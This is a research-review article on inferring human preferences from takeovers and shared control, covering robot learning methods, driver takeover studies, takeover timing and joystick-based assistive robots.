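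Progress over a window is the sum of the changes at each step. A takeover therefore suggests that the sum was too low, but doesn't show which steps were responsible. If a robot normally gains 10 units of value in 20 steps but has gained none, it might have lost about 10 units in one bad step and behaved normally in the rest, or it might have gained nothing throughout. The human would step in at the same moment in both cases.

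Expert Intervention Learning marks a longer stretch before each takeover as bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), used the last 15 steps because their small robot car planned 15 steps ahead, about three meters, and usually planned its way into bad states. They considered the driver's reaction time less important because it was usually much shorter. If a driver waits to see whether the car will correct itself, 15 steps could be too few.

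If the engineer blames a longer stretch, it is more likely to include the real mistake, but it also includes more good steps. The engineer could instead ask the person which segment was worst. Jeon and colleagues describe a hypothetical kind of feedback in which a human picks out the segment of a trajectory with the highest reward, and the same formula would work for the segment with the lowest. This takes extra time, but it separates what went wrong from when the person lost patience.

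Methods that attach a reward or penalty to the takeover itself, such as RLIF and Q-OIL's training algorithm, depend heavily on which actions are blamed for the takeover.

### What the human expects the learner to do

People usually have to decide before they see what the learner will do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık build this into their method, MILE. Their human has a mental model of the robot, which predicts the robot's action a′ in state s, and steps in when their own action a looks sufficiently better:

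P(take over | a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward after action a, and E is the average over the actions the human expects from the robot. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. This formula is a probit model.

With an advantage of 1 and an effort of 2, the probit model predicts a takeover 16% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier formula. The predictions differ mainly because the two formulas assume different amounts of randomness in the human's choices. This difference matters little if the learner fits the model to data, but an engineer can't use a value of c from one formula in the other.

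The driver's mental model of the car is a more important addition. A driver who expects the car to steer back toward the middle will see no reason to take over, even if it is about to leave the road. The decision whether to take over therefore shows how well the driver expects the car to drive.

Korkmaz and Bıyık don't need to know Q because they assume that the human picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two values of Q then equals the difference between the actions' log probabilities. They train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the mental model, to predict when people step in and what they do. Steps without a takeover count as evidence in the same equation, so the learner can learn from them without copying its own actions.

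On a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, their method reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while the competing methods improved little. In a study with ten people, who took over about 30% to 40% of the time, the model also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Its advantage in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulated humans took over according to the same model.

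*Q-OIL* criticizes models that look only at the present state and action, but its comparison of prediction rules didn't include this one. Korkmaz and Bıyık name the missing history as a limitation, along with the assumption that people know accurately what the robot will do. They suggest that a person's expectations could change while watching, which might reconcile the two accounts. Someone who has watched a gripper fumble for ten seconds expects it to keep fumbling, so the expected advantage of stepping in grows even though no single action has become worse.

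### Silence as "good enough"

Most of a log contains no takeovers at all. Expert Intervention Learning turns this silence into a constraint. Spencer and colleagues give each action in each state a cost, where lower is better, and set a threshold B. The learner then looks for costs that satisfy three rules:

- In uninterrupted stretches, cost(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, cost(s, a) > B.
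- While the human is in control, cost(s, a) < cost(s, a′) for every other action a′.

Training penalizes the learner in proportion to how far it breaks a rule. For an uninterrupted step, the penalty is max(0, cost(s, a) − B), which is zero once the cost is below B. After that, seeing the same action go uninterrupted again changes nothing. MEReQ is less cautious, because it counts uninterrupted steps as expert behavior. The car that drives 30 centimeters too close to the line satisfies the rule for uninterrupted steps, but so would a car in the middle of the lane, and the rule does not favor the first car over the second.

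Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. The expert stepped in to prevent collisions and jerky steering.

| Method | Human-controlled steps before collisions stopped | Jerkiness of final steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
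| Human driver | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

HG-DAgger, which learns only from the steps where the human is driving, needed less human driving but wove through the turn. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to training data full of jerky recoveries. They also proved that a policy can imitate takeovers almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. Adding the stretches where the human did not intervene made the steering much smoother, though the test covered only one expert and one corner.

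The last column shows the limits of learning what the expert finds "good enough". The human kept an average of 68 centimeters from obstacles, while the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning kept only 40. The expert didn't step in over distance as such, so the car couldn't learn from the expert's silence to keep further away. The other two methods don't use silence, and their cars also came much closer to obstacles than the human did, at 34 centimeters for cloning and 44 for HG-DAgger.

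Expert Intervention Learning assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the car's behavior stops being good enough. In simulation, where a programmed expert did that, it needed the fewest expert steps of all the methods. This advantage depended on the expert's threshold for taking over, because stepping in too readily wasted effort and tolerating almost everything gave the learner too little to learn from. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an alert, consistent expert.

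### Inattention, trust and effort

Someone who isn't looking can't approve of anything. If w is the probability that the driver is watching, the chance of a takeover becomes

P(take over) = w / (1 + exp(−β(D − c)))

Suppose β is 1, taking over requires no effort, and the driver's own driving would be better than the learner's by 3. A driver who always watched would take over 95% of the time, but one who watches half the time takes over only 48% of the time. A learner that assumes constant attention infers that D is about −0.1, meaning the two drive about equally well. It can never infer a positive D from this driver, however badly the learner drives, because the takeover rate can't exceed 50%.

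Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver has to supervise. Drivers then look away from the road and other relevant areas more than in ordinary driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found a difference of about half a standard deviation (95% interval 0.29 to 0.73), with no sign that journals had left out studies with weaker results.

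Some of those glances were at the instrument panel, where drivers may have been checking on the automation. But glances at other things away from the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations.

The evidence on side tasks, such as texting, is weaker. Drivers did slightly more of them under automation overall, by 0.28 standard deviations, but most of this came from three simulator studies. On real roads the difference was 0.11 and could easily be due to chance. The test for missing studies also suggested publication bias here. These results support the claim that a learner should give less weight to the absence of a takeover, especially over a short period, but not the claim that drivers generally stop supervising. A driver who glances away for two seconds may miss a wobble, but will probably notice if the car spends a minute in the wrong lane.

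The number of silent steps can also mislead the learner. Suppose a driver stays silent 95% of the time when the car drives well and 73% of the time when it drives badly. One silent decision then favors good driving by 1.3 to 1. If the car records ten steps per second and treats each as a separate decision, five quiet seconds favor good driving by about half a million to 1. But the driver may have looked at the road and decided only once in that time. The learner should count decisions rather than time steps. An engineer might estimate the number of decisions using a camera that tracks the driver's eyes.

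Trust affects both attention and expectations. In two of the studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, drivers with experience of partial automation did more side tasks, or spent more time looking at them, while the automation was on. If this is common, the absence of a takeover becomes weaker evidence as people get used to a system, which is also when the log starts to fill with long drives without takeovers. Trust can also keep an attentive driver from taking over, because they expect the car to correct itself.

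The meta-analysis is less informative about effort because it doesn't measure c, the cost of switching between supervising and driving. It found no overall difference in mental workload between the two, so supervising isn't necessarily restful. However, in the five studies of reported workload where people had a side task in both conditions, they found ordinary driving more demanding, by 0.58 standard deviations. Someone in the middle of a message may therefore have more to lose by taking the wheel, and may put up with worse driving first.

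### Errors that fix themselves

An attentive person may also leave an obvious error alone because it will probably go away. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often errors go away without help when language-model agents work on websites and in desktop programs. They collected 1,259 runs and marked 1,403 errors, such as typing a city into the address bar instead of the departure field. Nobody stepped in, so they could see what the agents did after each error.

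The agents fixed 725 of the errors themselves. On one set of tasks, mostly in desktop programs, they fixed 54.8%, typically within two steps. On a separate set of web tasks, they fixed 32.8%, typically within three. Some repairs took up to 78 steps. The rate also varied between the models, none of which is current, from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A supervisor who knows these odds has a good reason to wait. Suppose stepping in costs c now, and that waiting adds a harm h if the error doesn't fix itself. If it fixes itself with probability p, waiting costs (1 − p)(c + h) on average, which is less than c whenever

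h < c · p / (1 − p)

With p at 54.8%, waiting is better as long as the added harm is less than about 1.2 times the effort of stepping in. At 32.8%, the added harm has to be less than about half the effort. This comparison leaves out the harm done while the error lasts. That harm is often small when an agent has typed in the wrong field, but a car heading for a barrier can do enormous harm in a second, so the driver should hardly ever wait.

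Waiting can also be a mistake. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they fixed some and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Easier tasks may account for part of this difference. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict which errors agents would fix on their own, and it did better than the existing methods they adapted for comparison. They didn't test whether using its predictions to decide when to step in would lead to more completed tasks.

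A learner that treats every step without a takeover as "good enough" will mislabel mistakes that the agent corrects itself. If an agent types the city into the address bar, notices and goes back, a supervisor who waited has not approved of the typing error. Expert Intervention Learning still counts the error as good enough unless a takeover follows soon enough for the error to fall among the steps marked as bad. A constraint on the total cost of the whole stretch without a takeover would fit the supervisor's decision better, because the supervisor tolerated the error and its correction together.

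## Why drivers take over and how they drive just afterward

In the choice models, a takeover suggests that the driver expected to drive better than the car. On real roads, drivers also take over because their exit is coming up, they want to go slightly faster, or they enjoy driving. Once in control, they typically need several seconds to settle, so even a driver with a clear preference may not show it right away.

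### Who starts a takeover and for what reason

In a system-requested takeover, the car alerts the driver that it is about to give up control, for example because the lane markings end ahead. In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver steps in unprompted. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, point out that driver-initiated takeovers are much more common on real roads, although most experiments study requested ones. A driver who starts a takeover doesn't always have a choice, for example when the car fails to slow for a pedestrian and gives no alert.

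Takeovers also differ by the level of the driving task they involve. Strategic takeovers serve the route, as when a driver leaves the highway. Maneuver takeovers are for a particular action, such as passing a truck, and control takeovers adjust the car's speed or steering from moment to moment. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Gershon and colleagues used these levels to classify 428 takeovers by 14 drivers of Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a hands-free highway system.

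A strategic takeover reveals where the driver is going but little about how they like the car to drive. Control takeovers reveal more about driving style but are the hardest to interpret, since a driver might make one to steer away from a truck drifting into the lane or just because they like to sit closer to the center.

### Drivers who gave their own reasons

Schwager and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking the drivers. The researchers lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting in southwestern Germany. The driver steered while the car controlled its speed, using map data on speed limits and curves as well as sensors that tracked the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, the driver recorded on a smartphone what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they would have preferred. The 17 drivers with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every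 1.7 minutes.

The shares below give each driver equal weight.

| Reason for the intervention | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferred a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preferred a different speed before or in a curve, turn or roundabout | 14.4% |
| Preferred to speed up earlier or slow down later at a new speed limit | 10.3% |
| Preferred stronger acceleration or a different following distance | 3.4% |
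| Traffic situation the system could not handle | 27.7% |
| System missed the vehicle ahead or followed the wrong one | 7.0% |
| System had the wrong speed limit or map data | 5.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

The first four rows are preferences and add up to 53.7%. The traffic situations were outside the system's operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for. In most of them, the driver braked for a red light or to give way.

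The study has no category for escaping danger. The closest is probably braking for a vehicle ahead that the system had missed or lost, which made up about 4% of interventions. Ignoring a red light could also lead to a crash, but a driver who knows that the car won't stop for red lights can brake as early and gently as usual, and the log then contains ordinary driving.

Many of these interventions were not takeovers in the sense used here. On straight roads, drivers made 73% of their adjustments with a lever that changes the car's target speed while the car stays in control. Without those adjustments, preference would account for roughly 43% of the total and traffic for 34%. Most of the lever adjustments set the target slightly above the speed limit, which is a real preference but one a manufacturer might not want its cars to learn.

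Preferences also differed widely between drivers. Six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the interventions to slow down later for a lower speed limit, and two never set the target speed above the limit. Different routes may explain some of this variation, but a single reward fitted to all the drivers would probably suit few of them.

The questionnaires offer some support for treating a lack of intervention as a sign that the car's driving was good enough. Of the 17 drivers, 13 said they were satisfied with the car's behavior where they hadn't intervened, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied overall (rank correlation −0.60). For interventions outside the system's domain, the correlation was weaker (−0.32) and could be due to chance. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers forgive a system for not doing what it was never meant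 to do, but 17 drivers are too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

### Road logs without reasons

Most takeover records have no such labels. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection of 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers in cars of 22 brands. Each car carried a device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In some clips openpilot was driving, and in others it only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the takeover to 10 seconds after it. Ten of the drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips.

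The driver's first action was to brake in 39.6% of the clips, to steer in 25.3% and to press the gas pedal in 13.5%. In another 7.9%, the driver did several of these at once. The remaining 13.7% show none of these actions. Wang and colleagues count them as cases where the system switched itself off, but they presumably also include drivers who pressed a cancel button.

Few of the takeovers were close calls. The typical car was 16 centimeters from the center of its lane. When a car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, it was typically 14.9 seconds from reaching it at their current speeds. Wang and colleagues found 285 clips in which this time was under 3 seconds or the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. These made up 1.8% of all clips and 5.1% of those in which the car was closing in on another vehicle.

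This search misses other dangers, such as a car leaving its lane. It also measures how close the danger came before the driver took over, not what would have happened without the takeover. When a driver notices trouble early and takes over calmly, the log shows wide safety margins. The 1.8% is therefore an estimate of how often drivers escaped danger late, and there may be many more cases in which they took over early enough to avoid it.

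Wang and colleagues also divide takeovers into planned and forced. In a planned takeover, the driver makes a deliberate maneuver, such as a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light. In a forced takeover, the driver reacts to a risk or to a limit of the system. A program labels a takeover planned if it detects signs of a planned maneuver, such as a turn signal, and forced otherwise. Its labels matched those of a panel of four experts on 84% of 500 test clips, but the experts judged that 23% of the takeovers it labeled forced were planned.

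Even a perfect version of this rule would not isolate the takeovers that show a driver's preferences. A driver may plan a takeover to stop at a red light that the car can't handle or to change lanes and pass a slow truck, but only the lane change shows how the driver would like the car to behave within its domain. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the whole collection was planned and what share was forced.

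The reason for a takeover may also lie outside the clip. Yang and colleagues examined 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 525 from Tesla's Autopilot, recorded in a long-running driving study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eight men drove each type of car. An algorithm grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after each one.

| Driving just after the takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
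|---|---|---|
| Little change in speed or steering | 67% | 62% |
| Strong braking from highway speed | 24% | 23% |
| Strong acceleration from low speed | 6% | 8% |
| Braking and large steering movements at low speed | 3% | 5% |
| Large turn to the right at low speed | – | 3% |

In the first two rows, the car turned onto a ramp or smaller road within a minute in about 40% to 50% of cases. When it did, the turn came on average about 15 seconds after a takeover with strong braking and 22 to 30 seconds after one with little change. A clip that ends ten seconds after the takeover would often show a driver slowing down on an open highway for no visible reason. A learner without access to the route might infer that the driver dislikes highway speeds.

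Yang and colleagues call the takeovers in the fourth row "evasive", but this label is doubtful because people also brake and turn the wheel a long way to drive around a corner. In the Autopilot group, these cars were going 18 miles per hour on average, and 11 of the 25 turned onto a ramp or smaller road within a minute, typically after about five seconds.

### What Tesla users say about switching off

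Interviews bring up reasons for takeovers that no vehicle log contains, though they can't show how often each reason leads to one. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, mostly men, whom they found through online communities. Most of the users had access to both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for ordinary streets.

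Many of the takeovers drivers described were precautions. One driver would take over before a left turn across oncoming traffic because letting the car try might cause an accident. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some such takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. Another user expected the car to get through corners safely but took over anyway because "it doesn't drive like me". The first driver was avoiding a danger that may not have existed and the second was acting on a preference about style, but the log could show the same steering for both.

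Other users were thinking of the people around them. One switched the system off near a woman with a dog, expecting no collision but fearing that the car would make an embarrassingly bad turn. Others took over because they were in a hurry or wanted to accelerate hard from a traffic light for fun. The same person might want the car to drive calmly the next day, so even a genuine preference may hold for only one trip.

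Some drivers switched off Full Self-Driving Beta when they were tired, because supervising it took more attention than driving. For them, taking over reduced effort rather than adding it, as is usually assumed. If the effort of taking over is c = −1 and the driver thinks that they and the car drive equally well, the choice formula with β = 1 predicts a takeover 73% of the time. From that rate, a learner that assumes c = 0 would wrongly infer that the driver expects to do better than the car by one unit of reward.

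The automation can also switch itself off because of the driver, and the resulting takeover is not evidence that the car was driving badly. Users reported that they had to take over when sunglasses hid their eyes from the car's camera, or when the car failed to detect a hand resting on the wheel.

Late escapes from danger seem to make up only a few percent of takeovers in everyday driving. Most of the rest happen because of the driver's preference or because the car is leaving the system's domain, in proportions that depend on the system. A speed controller that ignores red lights will produce many takeovers at red lights, and a highway system will produce many near exits. A test program that tells its drivers to step in only for safety would have a very different mixture.

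### Pooling the reasons

The Porsche data allow a rough estimate of how much a learner loses by ignoring the reasons. Suppose it wants to know whether drivers would like the car to go faster or slower. It treats each intervention as a choice between the two:

P(faster) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Here Δ is the extra reward the driver gets from going faster. The next table totals the drivers' detailed labels, leaving out the few interventions about following distance. The second and third columns are percentages of all interventions.

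| Interventions the learner uses | Faster | Slower | Share faster | Inferred Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 43.9 | 8.7 | 83% | 1.6 |
| Preferences, red lights and giving way | 43.9 | 28.6 | 61% | 0.4 |

Adding the stops for traffic reduces the inferred preference for speed to about a quarter of its size, although nobody's wishes have changed. If the learner uses only pedal presses and ignores the lever, the pooled data split 51% to 49%, and the preference almost disappears. (This assumes that drivers used the lever only on straight roads.)

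The learner can avoid this error if its record of the state includes the red light and the fact that the car won't stop for it. Braking is then the best choice under almost any sensible reward, so it doesn't count as evidence about the driver's preferred speed.

Emergencies can distort an average even when they are rare. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. Among the close calls involving other traffic, the median jerk was 6.7 m/s³. Suppose calm takeovers have a jerk of 1 m/s³ and the learner uses squared jerk as a feature. If 2% of takeovers are emergencies with a jerk of 6.7 m/s³, they raise the average squared jerk from 1 to about 1.9. Maximum-entropy methods match average features, so unless its predictions include the same emergencies, the learner will infer that drivers mind jolts less than they do.

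### How long drivers take to act

Takeover time is the delay between the alert or event that calls for a takeover and the driver's first response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the overall mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 meters in 2.72 seconds.

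| Urgency of the situation | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| High | 2.25 s |
| Medium | 3.03 s |
| Low | 3.95 s |

A learning algorithm that assigns blame to the steps just before a takeover should account for this delay. A three-second window suits the average case, but it is too long in an emergency and too short when the driver has plenty of time. The right length also depends on what the driver was doing and whether they had taken over before. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the delay, and drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were one second faster the next time.

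These figures apply only to takeovers that the driver had to make, and only five of the 129 studies used real cars. A driver who takes over to pass a truck isn't responding to an alert and may have been thinking about passing for half a minute. No sensor records when they first wanted to change lanes.

### Overshooting and settling down

Drivers' first movements after a takeover are often poor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, had 15 people steer around an obstacle on a test rig that connected real vehicle hardware to a simulated road. They describe three stages. For about a second after the alert, the drivers hardly steered. Between roughly two and six seconds, they overshot and corrected, and then their steering became stable.

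Drivers may overshoot partly because they start to steer before they have finished looking around, which makes the first turn of the wheel partly a guess. Eye tracking showed that skilled drivers started to steer 1 to 1.5 seconds before they had finished looking, and novices 2.5 to 3.5 seconds before. Sensors on the drivers' arms also showed that skilled drivers needed about 6 to 7 seconds to regain steady muscle control, and novices 9 to 11 seconds.

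However, any driver avoiding an obstacle has to turn the wheel a long way and then straighten it, even one who has been driving manually for an hour. The experiment had no group of manual drivers avoiding the same obstacle, so we can't tell how much of the second stage was overshoot.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) varied the urgency instead. (Li, Xuan and Li are not the group behind FailPoint-X.) Forty people in a driving simulator had to avoid a vehicle blocking the road, with three or five seconds' warning and in light or heavy traffic.

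| Warning and traffic | Steering reversals per minute | Average speed | Time until back in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, light | 8.9 | 65 km/h | 6.9 s |
| 3 seconds, light | 13.8 | 53 km/h | 7.6 s |
| 5 seconds, heavy | 14.1 | 53 km/h | 8.8 s |
| 3 seconds, heavy | 14.6 | 45 km/h | 9.7 s |

Braking also rose, from 1.1 presses per minute in the least urgent condition to 3.1 in the most urgent. The same 40 people drove in all four conditions, so differences between drivers' preferences can't explain the pattern. The effect is modest, since the extra steering reversals amount to about one more turn of the wheel over such short periods. Drivers turned the wheel more often in the urgent conditions, but not significantly further. Li and colleagues excluded every run that ended in a collision, so these averages leave out the worst driving.

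*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) measured how long drivers took to settle after less dramatic takeovers. It analyzed 704 takeovers in a simulated city, where the car prompted drivers to take over at places such as crosswalks and a complicated intersection. Steering leveled off after about eight seconds and speed after eight to ten. Heart rate took longer, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing when the measurements ended.

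Other studies that Gruden and colleagues review found longer times. In three experiments where drivers had to say when they felt stable, the average times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, for more than five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of drivers spent over ten seconds of every minute outside their lane.

An engineer could discard the first ten seconds of every takeover, but this might leave very little data. In the obstacle experiment, drivers had control for only about 10 seconds in the easiest condition and 17 in the hardest. The clips in ADAS-TO end ten seconds after the takeover, and Yang and colleagues grouped their takeovers by the same ten-second window, so both may largely describe drivers who are still settling back into driving.

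Drivers who have been supervising the car may settle sooner than these simulator results suggest. Gruden and colleagues' participants were playing a puzzle game on a phone until the car alerted them to take over, whereas Autopilot and Super Cruise require the driver to watch the road. Measuring settling times separately for attentive drivers would help in choosing how much of the driving after a takeover to discard.

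### Compared with driving all along

Steering that has become stable isn't necessarily normal. Gruden and colleagues compared each moment of a takeover with later moments of the same takeover, so a driver who steadily drove too fast would count as settled. To measure the effect of taking over, researchers have to compare driving after a takeover with continuous manual driving.

Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018) made this comparison for an ordinary maneuver in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*. In one simulator drive, 29 people drove manually throughout and overtook 12 slow vehicles. In another, a partly automated system controlled the car until they took over to overtake, again 12 times. The overtaking lane was always empty and there was no emergency.

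| Measure | Manual throughout | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Time before signaling | 6.00 s | 7.08 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.73 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Variation in lane position | 1.39 m | 1.45 m |

After a takeover, the drivers pulled out to overtake about a second later and more sharply, with peak sideways acceleration about 20% higher. The difference was larger when they left their lane than when they returned to it, which suggests that they were adjusting to the car as they drove. It shrank after about the sixth overtaking maneuver but didn't disappear. Their speed also varied more after a takeover, and this did not improve with practice.

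The controls may explain part of the difference. Most drivers switched off the automation by turning the wheel more than two degrees, and Madigan and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have made them turn more sharply. A driver who steers against an active system also works against its forces, so the logged wheel movements reflect both the driver and the system.

A simple model shows how this could affect an inferred reward. Let a be the peak sideways acceleration. Suppose that overtaking briskly adds b · a to the driver's reward and discomfort subtracts ½ · k · a². The reward is highest when a = b/k. Given b, the learner infers k = b/0.73 from manual driving and k = b/0.88 from takeovers. The second value is 17% lower, so learning from takeovers would underestimate how much the driver minds sideways acceleration.

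### Three sources of harsh driving

A driver may turn hard or brake suddenly after a takeover because the situation requires it, because they are out of practice with the car's current speed and steering, or because they like to drive that way. Only the last cause is a preference, and identifying each cause requires a different comparison.

| Source | Comparison that isolates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
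| The situation | Same people, different urgency | Steering reversals rise from 8.9 to 14.6 per minute |
| Lack of practice | Same people and maneuver, with and without a takeover | Sideways acceleration rises from 0.73 to 0.88 m/s² |
| Preference | Different people in the same calm situation, after they have settled | Six of 17 commuters do most of the late slowing |

The last example is imperfect because the commuters drove different routes. An engineer can't subtract a fixed allowance for the first two sources. In the obstacle experiment, heavy traffic added 5.2 steering reversals per minute when drivers had five seconds' warning, but only 0.8 when they had three.

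It is especially hard to tell from a road log whether the situation required harsh driving, because that depends on what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. In a simulator, researchers place the obstacle, so they know the car would have hit it. But they also stage the emergency and require the driver to respond, so simulator studies can't show how common emergencies are or why people take over by choice.

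In about 35% of the clips from Wang and colleagues, openpilot was controlling the car, and those recordings include the speed it planned for the next few seconds. An engineer could use the planned speed to check whether the car was already going to brake, but it would not show how other drivers would have reacted or whether openpilot would have changed its plan a moment later.

A situation may require hard braking only because nobody braked earlier, as with the child standing at the curb. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine dashcam images from the 285 close calls. In 59.3% of the close calls, the model found a visible warning sign, such as the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, at least three seconds before the takeover. If the model is right, a driver who had been in control throughout could often have slowed down gently.

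A person's calm manual driving is the best evidence of their style, and road logs could capture it if they continued for a minute or more after each takeover. But people may want a car to drive differently from how they drive themselves. After the overtaking experiment, 60% of participants preferred a system that overtook for them when they used the turn signal, although its path differed from the one they had steered.

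## Inferring intentions when human and machine share control

After a full takeover, the car follows only the driver's steering, even if the driver needs a few seconds to settle. In shared control, the person and the machine control the system at the same time, so the person's input depends partly on what the machine is doing. Someone who pushes a joystick left may want a robot arm to go left, or may only want to stop it from going too far right.

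### How a machine guesses the goal

A machine that helps someone reach for an object has to work out which object they want. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, do this with the maximum-entropy model, using costs in place of rewards. Let x be the state, u the user's input and g a possible goal. Q_g(x, u) is the total cost of reaching g if the user gives input u now and acts as well as possible afterward, and V_g(x) is the lowest total cost of reaching g from x. The model is

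P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

An input that costs one unit more than the best one is therefore 37% as likely. The machine uses the model like this:

1. It starts with a probability for each goal.
2. After each input, it multiplies the probability of every goal by P(u | x, g) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
3. For each action it could take, it averages the expected cost over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average.
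4. The user's input and the machine's action both move the arm, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose a mug is ahead of the arm on the left and a can is ahead on the right, and the machine initially assigns each the same probability of being the user's target. The user pushes left, which is the best input for reaching the mug but has a cost one unit higher than the best input for reaching the can. The probability that the user wants the mug rises to 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and after three such pushes it reaches 95%. The machine can help before it has identified the target, however, because moving forward brings the arm closer to both objects.

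In one experiment, people used a joystick to line up a fork above a piece of food. They finished faster with the new method than with an older one that helped only when its confidence in the goal was high enough. The older method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that level and was below it 69% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the user has one fixed goal and pushes the joystick as if the machine weren't helping. Javdani and colleagues state this assumption and avoid one error it could cause by inferring the goal only from the user's inputs. Some other methods infer the goal from where the arm has moved. If the machine moved the arm toward the mug, those methods would raise the estimated probability that the mug was the goal, even without any input from the user.

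However, their own recordings show that assistance affects those inputs too. When ten people used the system to grasp objects, some left most of the work to the arm and only nudged it toward the right object. One never pushed along one of the three axes, because the arm was already moving that way. Others often pushed against the arm, apparently because they didn't like how it was approaching the object. In the food experiment, the machine sometimes located the food incorrectly and kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. A steady push to one side could then be a response to the machine's error rather than a wish to move further to that side.

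### Pushing against an active machine

A common way to share control is linear blending, which takes a weighted average of the two inputs:

executed command = (1 − α) · human input + α · machine input

Here α is the machine's share. Suppose steering runs from −1 (fully right) to +1 (fully left), and each side has a share of one half. The car is drifting toward the right-hand line and the driver wants gentle steering of +0.2, but the machine supplies −0.4. The driver has to find an input h for which

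0.5 · h + 0.5 · (−0.4) = +0.2

The answer is +0.8. A learner that copies the driver's input learns to steer four times as hard as the driver wanted.

Part of the +0.8 offsets the machine's steering, and part makes up for blending, which halves the driver's input. In systems that add the two inputs, the driver supplies the difference between the steering they want and the machine's, which here is +0.6. The next table shows how the driver's input changes with the machine's behavior when the driver always wants +0.2.

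| Machine's steering | Driver's input with equal blending | Driver's input when the two are added |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the driver wants to go left but steers right, because the machine is going too far left. More data won't remove this error if the machine makes the same mistake on the same bend every time.

An engineer could instead train the learner on the executed command, which is +0.2 in every row. But this works only if the driver has fully compensated for the machine. A driver who cautiously supplies only +0.5 against the machine's −0.4 gets +0.05. The machine's share can also be too large to overcome. If α is 0.75, the driver would need an input of +2.0, twice the maximum, and even with the wheel turned fully left the car would steer at −0.05. Neither the driver's input nor the executed command then matches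 what the driver wanted. If the log contains both inputs and the value of α, the learner can at least detect that the driver was at the limit.

### Evidence that people adapt

The blending example assumes that the driver's wishes stay the same while the machine acts. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, tested whether a robot can change a person's goal. They asked 51 people to clear two bottles from a table by guiding a robot arm with a joystick. Each person chose which bottle the robot should take first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice.

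Each participant worked with one of three versions of the robot. One always went for its own bottle, and another followed the person's choice. The third estimated how willing the person was to switch, and kept going for its own bottle only with people who seemed willing. With the third version, 12 of 16 people guided the robot to its own bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 of them did so in the last trial. Only 2 of 17 people changed goals with the version that followed them. People trusted the third version about as much as the one that followed them, so they didn't seem to resent the pressure.

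A learner that assumes fixed goals would infer the wrong preferences from these logs. Suppose half of all users prefer the left bottle, and three quarters of those follow the robot to the right one, while everyone who prefers the right bottle stays with it. When someone ends up guiding the robot to the right bottle, the probability that they preferred it from the start is 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%, but the learner would estimate it at nearly 100%.

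The experiment probably made switching easy, because it hardly matters which of two bottles a robot picks up first. Nikolaidis and colleagues also told people in the two adaptive conditions that the robot had a mind of its own. Someone who wanted a particular medicine would presumably be harder to persuade.

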